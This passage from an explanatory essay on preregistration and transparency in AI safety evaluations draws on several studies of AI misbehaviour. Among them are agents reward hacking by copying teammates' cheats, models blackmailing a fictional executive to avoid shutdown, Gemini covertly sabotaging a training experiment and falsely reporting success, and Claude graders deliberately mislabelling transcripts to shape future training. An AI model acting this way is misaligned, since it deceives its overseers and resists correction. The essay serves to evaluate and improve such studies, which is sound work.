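An example shows how much difference a plan can make. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and an evaluator writes ten equivalent wordings of the same prompt and runs each 100 times. Each wording will produce five incidents on average, but some will produce more and some fewer by chance.

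The chance of exactly *k* incidents in 100 runs is C(100, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs go wrong. This gives 0.6% for no incidents, 3.1% for one and 8.1% for two, so a single wording has an 11.8% chance of showing a rate of 2% or less. The same formula gives a 12.8% chance of 8% or more. The chance that at least one of the ten wordings does so is one minus the chance that none of them does:

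| | A rate of 2% or less | A rate of 8% or more |
|---|---|---|
| One particular wording | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| None of the ten | 0.882¹⁰ ≈ 28% | 0.872¹⁰ ≈ 25% |
| At least one of the ten | 72% | 75% |

A developer who reports only the wording with the lowest rate can therefore publish a rate of 2% or less about 72% of the time. A campaign group that reports only the wording with the highest rate can publish 8% or more about 75% of the time. In 52% of such experiments, both can do so from the same data without fabricating anything.

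This calculation assumes that every wording has the same true rate and that all 1,000 runs are independent. Real wordings usually differ, which makes extreme results easier to find. Runs of the same wording may also resemble each other, especially at low temperature, so 100 of them may contain much less information than 100 independent runs. But if all ten wordings share a scenario with some quirk, their results will tend to rise and fall together, so picking among them makes less difference.

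Larkfield, the invented evaluator from the earlier specimens, could rule out both headlines by registering this plan for Calder AI's Osprey 2:

> We will test version 0417 of Osprey 2 from 4 to 8 May 2026, and will stop if any other version answers. The model will attempt one hacking exercise, worded ten ways, 100 times per wording. The full prompts are attached. Every run will use temperature 1 and end after 40 tool calls. We will repeat a run only if the connection fails, and will report how often this happens. A run counts as misbehaviour if the model attacks a computer outside the exercise. We will count refusals as runs without misbehaviour and report how many there were. The grading model and its prompt are attached. Two of us will check 100 of its labels, chosen at random, and publish the rate of disagreement. Our main result is the share of all 1,000 runs in which the model misbehaved.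 We will publish it whatever it is, alongside the results for all ten wordings, and will not feature any single wording in the title or summary. During piloting we tried 14 wordings on Osprey 1 and dropped four that it misunderstood. We have not yet run Osprey 2. We will label any other analysis exploratory.

The combined result is also more precise. With 1,000 independent runs, it will fall within about 1.4 percentage points of the true 5% in 95% of such experiments. The developer and the campaign group will then have the same number to discuss, even if they disagree about whether 5% is acceptable.

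### Departing from the plan

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Researchers who have tried it found that they had to change their plans, and the better researchers published a list of the changes.

Gringras registered the study on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free public registry, and then discovered that the questions labelled as a sycophancy test actually asked for facts about AI. Gringras registered an addendum with a proper sycophancy test and kept the old questions as a comparison. The paper's table of deviations also lists a sixth model, a different statistical method and a configuration error that halved the output limit for the scaffolds. A reader can read this table in a few minutes, whereas Goldacre and colleagues needed hours to reconstruct the same information for a drug trial.

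A table like this can also show that a small change mattered. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models leave out medical information. Its registered plan excluded empty answers, but the published analysis counted GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful omissions. The paper's comparison of planned and actual analyses discloses that five of the six models met the first hypothesis under the registered rule, and GPT-5.2 did not. A rule for excluding invalid answers can therefore decide a model's result, which the person writing the plan may not expect.

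Developers can preregister their studies too. OpenAI researchers did so for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which they tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. For each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they used the rate in these replies to forecast the rate after release.

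The researchers' primary hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. A secondary hypothesis was that the forecasts would also beat ones based on OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. They registered the plan on 6 March 2026, before release. They improved their method and updated the forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. Afterwards they found and corrected two errors. The table gives the p-value at each stage. A p-value is the chance of seeing results at least this favourable if the forecasts were no better, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

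| Version | Primary hypothesis | Secondary hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The primary hypothesis failed at every stage, including after the researchers made two corrections. One correction strengthened the forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests. The other replaced a mistyped rate of 74 per 100,000 with the correct 267.7, because the error had made the simple assumption look worse than it was. The final secondary result passed the usual test, but the researchers wrote that it should not be described as confirmatory because they had made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

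This is unusually candid for a company writing about its own method. The abstract is less candid because it mentions the comparison with OpenAI's usual tests but not the failure of the primary hypothesis, which appears later in the paper. Authors who register a plan can still put their best result first, but readers who check the plan can see that a different hypothesis was primary.

### When the result decides a release

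If a developer will use an evaluation to decide whether to release a model, the plan needs to specify not just the statistics but also the threshold, how much effort the developer will put into elicitation, and what it will do if the model crosses the threshold.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and complained that the companies rarely explained how test results determined their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the company's high-risk threshold and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave no thresholds for its hacking tests. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which of them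 affected its decision.

Developers have since improved in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains one threshold plainly enough that readers can at least understand Anthropic's judgment and disagree with it. The threshold is whether the model could in practice replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not.

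The same card also shows why the rule for interpreting a result should be set before the test is run. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to influence people. The score fell in the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic must have known before the test that the targets would be simulated. If no score could have shown that the model crossed the threshold, the company should have said so in advance. The card's summary does not mention any such rule, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would also have classed a low score as inconclusive.

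According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets the company use all its evidence, including evidence that no single test captures, but it also gives the company more room to reach the conclusion it wants. A developer can limit that room by writing down, before the tests, which results would worry it most and who will make the final judgement.

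If a developer uses a threshold, it has to choose one that the test can measure. Suppose it wants to release a model only if the rate of some misbehaviour is below 1%, so it requires no incidents in 300 runs. A model with a true rate of 1% will pass about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), which may be acceptable. But a much safer model, with a rate of 0.1%, will fail about 26% of the time, and the developer will then be tempted to call the incident a glitch and rerun the test. If it allows itself five attempts, the model with the 1% rate has a 22% chance of passing at least once. The plan therefore has to cover what happens after a failure.

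Elicitation is harder to specify in advance because there is always one more prompt to try. Stein-Perlman gives examples of how much it can matter. Meta had concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's reasoning was wrong. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Anthropic had planned to give models ten attempts at such tasks but later gave them one. In a drug trial, researchers would be expected to declare this as a change to the main outcome.

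The best solution is to register a minimum effort: the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the working days skilled people will spend on prompts. Testers who think of something better can still try it if they report its results separately. The plan sets a minimum because extra effort can reveal a danger the planned test missed, whereas a tester who stops early has not shown that the danger is absent.

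Calder AI's rule for Osprey 2 might read:

> We will allow Osprey 2 to use the internet unsupervised only if it attacks no outside target in 300 runs. Before the runs, two engineers will each spend ten working days on prompts and tools that might provoke an attack. If it attacks even once, a person will have to approve every connection the released model makes. We may retrain the model and test it again on new exercises, but we will publish the result of every attempt. If we cannot interpret a result, we will treat it as a failure.

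A developer is most likely to resist the last sentence, because a flawed test could then delay a safe model. But the developer designs the test, and without this rule a flawed test would be as useful to it as a good result. The rule gives the developer a reason to find the flaws before the deadline.

### Two objections

Vaccaro argues that researchers who register a plan can still explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. She is replying to critics who worry that registration will stifle discovery, since researchers often find the most interesting behaviour when they are looking for something else. Gringras's study supports her. After the main experiment, Gringras noticed that the scaffold with the worst scores had been removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions, which led to the finding about question formats. Gringras designed a new experiment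 to investigate, froze the design before running it and still labelled the results as exploratory, though they are among the most useful in the paper.

Writing a plan first still has drawbacks. Journals and newspapers prefer a firm finding to a tentative one, and a confirmatory study takes time, during which the developer may withdraw the model. A researcher who has followed a plan may also have to report an analysis that now looks like a mistake. An evaluator who stumbles on a dangerous behaviour should warn the developer immediately, whatever the plan says. One incident is enough to show that a model can do something, but the plan matters for claims about how often the model does it or claims that it never does.

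The other objection is that any plan is arbitrary. If there are thousands of reasonable ways to run an evaluation, registering one does not make it the right one. Vaccaro concedes this and suggests that researchers register a set of versions and a rule for combining them, as Larkfield did with its ten wordings.

Gringras's results show why several versions of an analysis are better than one. In the main analysis, a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first lowered safety scores by 0.8 percentage points, but 74% of 384 exploratory versions showed a significant improvement. For the scaffold that removed the answer options, all 18 versions in a smaller planned set showed a significant difference, so readers can rely on that result much more than on the finding about the first scaffold.

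The rule for combining the versions should suit the question. An average is right for estimating how often ordinary users will see a problem. An attacker will look for the wording that works best, so a test of resistance to attack should focus on the worst case. But reporting the highest of ten rates would produce the same 8% figure as the campaign group's headline. Larkfield can avoid this by registering a second stage, in which it runs the worst wording another 500 times and reports only the new runs. The rate will fall back towards 5% if the first result was due to chance, but stay high if the wording does make the problem more likely.

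Larkfield still chose the ten wordings. Someone who thinks they were too gentle or too provocative can register and run ten others, as long as Larkfield publishes its own after the study.

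## Making registration work when experiments cost almost nothing to rerun

Readers have to take one sentence in Larkfield's plan on trust: "We have not yet run Osprey 2." This is less of a worry in a drug trial, because patients who have not enrolled cannot have produced any results. But once an AI model is on sale, researchers can privately find out which version of an experiment works before registering it.

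### Is a one-dollar experiment worth registering?

Some economists use language models as cheap stand-ins for human subjects. One of them, John Horton, argued in the first version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) that registration was unlikely to work for such experiments. He wrote that a registry makes sense when each experiment has a high fixed cost, but he found it hard to see the benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. He wanted researchers to make their experiments "push button" reproducible instead, so that anyone could copy the code, rerun it and see whether small changes in wording altered the result.

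In a revision from February 2026, Horton, Filippas and Manning recommend two safeguards against what they call prompt hacking, and registration is not one of them. Researchers should publish their code and repeat the experiment with many versions of the prompt. The three followed their own advice when they asked a model whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, had the model write ten variations, and then had it write ten more that were meant to draw different answers. (Horton advises Anthropic, and all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for their experiments.)

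Vaccaro replies that these experiments should be registered because they are so cheap to rerun. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices but cost too much to repeat until one works. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments with AI agents are cheap and flexible, so researchers can vary them until one works. Vaccaro adds that researchers widely accept registries for reviews of published studies, even though reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing. Publishing code lets others repeat the version a researcher chose but does not show the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

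Vaccaro has the better argument for safety research. Horton's alternative depends on critics being able to rerun the experiment, and often they can't, because the prompts are secret or the developer has withdrawn the model or not yet released it. Even when critics can rerun the experiment, someone has to spend the time doing it.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah found a way to rely less on researchers' honesty about their piloting. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, they propose that researchers register a plan for a model that no company has released. (P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result.) The protocol works like this:

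1. The researcher tries out prompts and settings on current models, as freely as they like, and settles on one procedure.
2. They register the procedure along with a rule for which future models are eligible. A stranger should be able to apply the rule to any new release. It might name the model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and cover what happens if a company launches an entirely new family.
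3. They wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. They run the registered procedure on it and report the result. If too many of its answers are unusable, by a limit set in the plan, they move on to the next eligible model.

Researchers cannot tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. The protocol also depends on the empirical claim that a prompt which misleads one model will often fail to mislead the next.

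To test that claim, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. For one, they asked models which of 100 peer reviews of scientific papers an AI had written. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer is none. For the other, they took 100 pairs of consecutive days from people's food diaries and asked which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, but a researcher promoting a diet might want models to pick it more often. They tried 11 configurations, some neutral and some slanted. In one, they told the model that polished or generic wording could be a sign of AI writing. In others, they changed the temperature or put ten items into a single request.

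They ran these on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Write H(m, c) = 1 if configuration c produces a false result on model m, and 0 if it does not. The mitigation rate is the share of false results that disappear on the next model:

mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0} ÷ #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and a next model exists}

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
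| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower 50% of the time |
| What counts as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |

The researchers also followed their own protocol. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced false results on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20.

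Across all usable combinations in the published results, the configurations misled models 24% of the time on the diaries and 12% on the reviews. A configuration that had already misled one model misled the next 27% of the time on the diaries and 26% on the reviews. So once the model changed, having searched for a misleading prompt barely raised a researcher's chance of a false result on the diaries, but roughly doubled it on the reviews.

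Most of the false results were small. With 100 pairs of diary days, a researcher would need about 59% to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and only two of the 44 false results reached that. Thomas and colleagues chose a lower threshold to detect small shifts, and the mitigation rate stayed high at most other thresholds. But the study provides little evidence on how often a large false effect would carry over.

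A researcher could try to game the protocol by registering the configuration with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had given false results on the most models so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of these attempts. Within each company's models, it stopped at least 50%, though there were few cases. Waiting for a newer model without registering a configuration would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher who was free to search would have found it.

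To check that the safeguard would not also block real findings, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. They compared how often an effect detected with one model showed up again with the next model with how often it showed up again when the same model was measured twice. They found no detectable difference at any effect size. The main drawback was the wait for the next eligible model, which would have averaged about two weeks for a researcher who registered on a random day in the period they studied.

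### Where the protocol fits in safety work

In the diary experiment, the facts being studied are in the diaries, so they stay the same whichever model reads them. Safety researchers usually study the model itself. When their result disappears on the next model, the original may have been an artefact, or the new model may behave differently. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a honeypot in more than half of its runs, but a researcher who then registered a honeypot test for the next model would have found no attacks when they ran it on GPT-6 Astra.

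The protocol therefore suits general claims, such as the claim that AI agents cheat more after seeing a fellow agent get away with it. If the claim fails on the next model, it was at least too broad. Since one new model may be unusual, researchers should name several follow-up models in the plan, as Thomas and colleagues did.

Testing a later model cannot settle whether an earlier one is safe to release. Calder AI has to decide now whether to release Osprey 2, and it cannot base that decision on a test of Osprey 3, which is a different model. To test a single model, the tester needs some other way to run the registered test on material that could not have shaped the plan.

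One option is to write 200 scenarios, lock half of them away and develop the prompts and scoring on the rest. After registering, the tester runs the locked half once. This removes lucky results, much as rerunning Larkfield's worst wording would, but it does not remove slant. A prompt that links polished writing to AI would skew a model's answers on unseen reviews as much as on familiar ones. Someone also has to prevent early access to the locked half, ideally an organisation with no stake in the result.

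A second team can catch slant in the choice of prompts because it writes its own. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported "emergent misalignment", in which models trained to write insecure code went on to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which retests this with a broader set of questions, compares two rates from the original work. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards because they showcased interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The effect appeared in both sets, but someone who saw only the eight questions would have thought it more than three times as common. However, a second team needs time, money and access to the model.

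For an unreleased model, the best substitute is for an outside evaluator to register the plan before receiving access. The developer knows when it switched the access on, so two organisations can vouch for the order of events instead of one. Writing the plan beforehand also leaves more of the access period for testing, which helps when that period is short. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra. The evaluator has to develop the test on an older model, as Larkfield did with Osprey 1, and should keep the prompts from the developer, who could otherwise train the new model to pass. (A later section explains how a hash commitment proves that a private plan has not changed.) A developer testing its own model has no comparable date of first access, because it has had some version of the model throughout training.

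### A registered study of cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work in each round.

Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The agent's instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the code had passed an automatic check.

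| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with an empty record, after being told that passing work is accepted | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem, having earlier seen an accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new problem, having earlier seen an empty record | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
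| In the same networks, without one | 2% |

Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a range for each predicted result. Registering one experiment at a time let him use earlier results to plan later experiments. An honest agent's note in the record failed to reduce cheating in one experiment, but a warning in the team chat reduced it in the next, so he registered another experiment to compare the two directly.

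Nobody else can check any of this yet, because Vaid stored the protocols in the project's own private repository and will release them with the published article. Until then, readers of the preprint cannot tell whether he registered other experiments and dropped them, or how closely the 17 followed their plans. A private repository is also weaker proof of when a protocol was written than a public registry, because the person who saves a file there can usually set its date. The models were already available, so he could have tried the experiments before writing the protocols. Depositing each protocol with the OSF, under an embargo if necessary, would have given it a reliable date.

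Vaid reports in the paper that about four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and that he repeated only the key conditions on other models. One of those, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, so the finding does not hold for every leading model. His primary estimate comes from a pooled analysis that he planned after the experiments had finished. He discloses this and treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory. He also discloses that he owns shares in a start-up that builds simulations of companies with many AI agents and might benefit from interest in how such agents behave together.

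Vaid's main result is probably sound for the model he tested most, because he found the effect repeatedly and it would be hard to get from rare cheating to 94% by choosing a convenient wording. Confidence in the smaller contrasts, such as which kind of warning works best, depends more on the unpublished plans. Vaid could strengthen the general claim by registering the main comparison for the next eligible model. This would take little compute, since most of his experiments used only 84 agents per condition.

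### When the plan is public

*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a set of four studies of safety instructions in groups of AI agents, labels the first study exploratory and links to a separate OSF registration for each of the others. The researchers registered the second study between its exploratory and confirmatory stages, and the third before collecting data. For the fourth, they documented two updates made after they substituted models. This record makes it much easier for readers to tell which results the researchers could have anticipated.

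Declared changes to a registered plan can still be large. For *IatroBench*, Gringras planned to score every response in the main run with a detailed method and to exclude pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 main responses received those scores, and another 540 scored responses came from a pilot. The plan also called for testing each model separately to see whether it withholds more from patients than from doctors, and three of five showed a significant difference. The abstract instead gives an average across models, from a test that Gringras added later. He also skipped a planned check of the detailed scores against doctors' judgement.

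An appendix discloses all of these changes. A simpler scoring method that covered all the responses also showed a gap, though a smaller one, so the general finding may well be right. But the headline figure is more exploratory than the subtitle, "A Pre-Registered Benchmark", suggests.

Thomas and colleagues' own study has a smaller discrepancy. They note in a footnote that GPT 5.4 was not among the pilot models listed in their registration, and that adding it does not affect the confirmatory analysis. It does affect the analysis, because all seven false results in the registered test came from GPT 5.4. But the change did not help them, since with the next most recent model, GPT 5.3 Chat, the protocol would have stopped five of five false results instead of six of seven.

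### A reader's check

Few people compare a paper with its registered plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The paper describes a free tool, also called RegCheck, that automates part of the comparison. The user uploads the plan and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as sample size or main outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in both, and a language model judges whether they agree. It quotes the passages so that the user can check the judgement. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool's accuracy. They built it for medicine and social science, but a reader could ask it to compare model versions or prompts.

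Ordinary chatbots are less suitable, partly because small changes in the request can alter their answers, and partly because a mistake about one item can influence the next. With or without software, the comparison has four parts:

1. Compare the registration date with the model's release date. If the plan came first, the researchers cannot have tuned it to the model unless they had early access, which their disclosure statement should mention. If the model came first, the result depends on their account of what they had already tried.
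2. Look for other registrations by the same team. Suppose a team privately registers five configurations, each with a 27% chance of producing a false result on the next model. If the chances are independent, at least one will succeed about 79% of the time (1 − 0.73⁵), and the team can publish only that one. AsPredicted, a popular registration site, blocks near-duplicates, and the OSF makes registrations public after an embargo, so a search may need repeating later.
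3. List every outcome in the plan and find it in the paper. Mark each one as reported, missing or changed, and note any that the researchers added. Then check whether the result in the abstract is the one that the plan called primary.
4. Compare the changes with the ones the researchers declared, and work out whether the conclusion would survive under the original plan. An undeclared change to the main outcome is a reason to treat the result as exploratory. So is a plan too vague for anyone to say whether the researchers followed it, a common fault according to Cummins and colleagues.

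## Releasing prompts, code and transcripts

A team can follow its registered plan and still publish a misleading score. If a bug makes some tasks in a hacking test impossible, or the model refuses to take part, a plan that counts every unsolved task as a failure will make the model look less dangerous than it may be. Outsiders can catch such faults only if they have the prompts, code and transcripts.

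| Item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Judge whether the scenario was realistic and whether the wording pushed the model towards one answer |
| Code | Rerun the test on the same model or another one, changing one thing at a time |
| Transcripts | Check that the runs scored as successes and failures really were |
| Item-level scores (the result for each question in each run) | Recalculate the result, drop faulty questions and compare models question by question |

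An aggregate score, such as "60% correct", doesn't show which questions a model got right. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 66 of the same questions correctly. If B got all of A's 60 right plus six more, a standard test for paired results gives a p-value of about 0.03, so B is probably better. If B got 26 questions right that A missed, and missed 20 that A got right, the p-value is about 0.46 and the gap could easily be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the item-level scores to tell them apart.

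Even a generous release can omit the versions that the researchers tried and dropped, and rerunning the published code does not reveal them. The researchers can fix this by releasing those versions too, or at least reporting how many there were and how each scored.

### Study 329 and Tamiflu

In two well-known cases in medicine, outsiders obtained the full records and reached a different conclusion. In 2001 Keller and colleagues reported on Study 329, an eight-week trial that compared the antidepressant paroxetine with an older drug and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. The maker of paroxetine, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, paid for the trial, and the paper called paroxetine generally well tolerated and effective. Study 329 was among the trials behind New York's 2004 lawsuit against the company.

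Le Noury, Healy, Jureidini and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They worked from the original protocol, the company's internal study report and, for 93 of the patients, the forms on which the investigators had recorded events as they happened. Scores on the main depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that chance could explain. They counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, about twice as many as the 2001 paper had reported. The earlier count was lower partly because the company had coded suicidal events as "emotional lability", which a reader of the summary tables could take for moodiness.

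The company let the reanalysis team view the forms only through a remote computer system, and checking those for about a third of the patients took roughly 1,000 hours.

The other case concerns Tamiflu, an influenza drug that governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling. In 2006 Cochrane's reviewers accepted that it reduced complications such as pneumonia, relying on a pooled analysis of ten company trials, eight of which had never been published in full. A Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out in 2009, and the reviewers then spent about four years trying to get the full trial reports from the manufacturer, Roche.

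Jefferson and colleagues published the new Cochrane review in 2014, based on the full reports of 20 Tamiflu trials and 26 of a similar drug. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital or prevented serious complications. Tamiflu also made some patients vomit.

The full reports did not settle the argument. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, funded indirectly by Roche, analysed the data patient by patient. Among people with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went to hospital, against 1.7% of those on placebo. Scientists still disagree about which patients to count, but they can now argue about the same trials.

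### What 6,390 transcripts showed

AISI has similarly examined transcripts from its own AI tests. It had each of nine models, from two developers it did not name, attempt 71 hacking tasks ten times, for 6,390 runs in all. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. To check whether these figures could be taken at face value, AISI staff read a sample of failed runs, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and had another AI model label some of the messages.

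The worst fault concerned a model that AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring software recorded each apology as a wrong answer, so one label covered both refusals and incorrect solutions, much as "emotional lability" had covered two very different events in Study 329. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

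Other faults were less obvious. Three models often stopped partway through a task and either declared it impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. Some models frequently replied without using any tool, so the software kept prompting them to continue, which used up their allowance of text. AISI had set the reasoning models to think at length, but those from one developer hardly did so. All of these faults could lower a model's score, and a lower score on a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look safer.

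AISI acknowledges that its method was rough. The initial reading covered only ten tasks, the AI labels only some of the runs, and AISI did not establish how many failures better prompts would have fixed. But simple checks, such as plotting the length of every transcript, were enough to expose the fault in B4, and any evaluator can do them before publishing a score.

### The blackmail dispute

In May 2025, Anthropic mentioned in its Claude 4 system card that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. The finding drew wide attention, but the card contained few details. Anthropic later published a full account, *Agentic Misalignment*, along with the code.

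In the main scenario, a model handles a fictional company's email. The emails show that Kyle, an executive, plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80% of the time.

Anthropic disclosed how much it had shaped the story. It wanted blackmail to look like the model's only way out, so the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic also published results from variations of the scenario. When the replacement had the same goals as the old model, and the old model had no instruction to pursue a particular goal, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1 stopped altogether.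 No model blackmailed him when there was no threat to the model and no conflict of goals.

Because the prompts were public, critics could argue about specific sentences in them. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist objected that the story was too bizarre to match any real use of the model, so nobody could say what real danger the test was meant to predict. Nostalgebraist then rewrote the story, making the staff more professional and replacing Claude's hurried shutdown with news that a company was switching one product feature from Claude to an OpenAI model. Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of 30 runs, but in about half it tried to resist the switch in other ways, such as inventing technical objections or telling colleagues about the affair. Nostalgebraist found this more worrying than Anthropic's result because the situation was more realistic.

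The critic then deleted an instruction that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In one rewritten version of the scenario, the model then resisted in none of ten runs. If it had still been resisting half the time, that result would have had a probability of about 0.1%, so the instruction clearly mattered in that version. But deleting it from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail, and readers could not have learned either fact from the 96% figure.

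One of the study's authors agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic but said the aim was an existence proof. Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail people even in far-fetched situations, and the test showed that the training had failed. The author also invited critics to build better tests, which anyone with ordinary paid access to the models could do. The blogger Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, likewise thought that Nostalgebraist was demanding unusual rigour from this one experiment.

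The reply is convincing about what Claude can do. But the 96% blackmail rate was measured with one carefully tuned prompt, so readers can infer very little from it about how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic reported that it knew of no real case.

The released code also leaves out most of the prompts the researchers tried. Anthropic disclosed that it had revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, described "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. If Anthropic released the discarded prompts with their blackmail rates, readers could see whether the behaviour appeared in many stories or only in a few.

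### The 2026 follow-up

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) published all the transcripts from a new set of experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, on a public website. In one scenario, a model helps run an AI training experiment that it has objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded.

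Transcripts help show how a model's suspicion that it is being tested relates to its behaviour, which the summary figures for GPT-6 Astra did not show. Gemini voiced such a suspicion in 12 of the 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspicion made a difference, but another team can add runs and count again.

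Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail just as badly in a scenario written for them. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Google, so readers may want to check the transcripts, all 240 of which are available.

They also tested AI graders by giving them 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction and asking whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. Claude graders often gave the wrong answer on purpose when the prompt told them that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 85.6% of its gradings, but in only 16.7% when told that "compliant" transcripts would be used that way instead. In some of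 its written reasoning, it acknowledged the refusal and then explained why a false label would have better consequences.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's false labels to 6.7%, but the model then mostly failed to give a usable label. Graders from other companies made far fewer errors, but the transcripts concerned surveillance and AI welfare, on which Claude models may have particularly strong views. Readers can't detect this kind of error if an evaluator publishes only the grader's totals.

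### The STREAM standard

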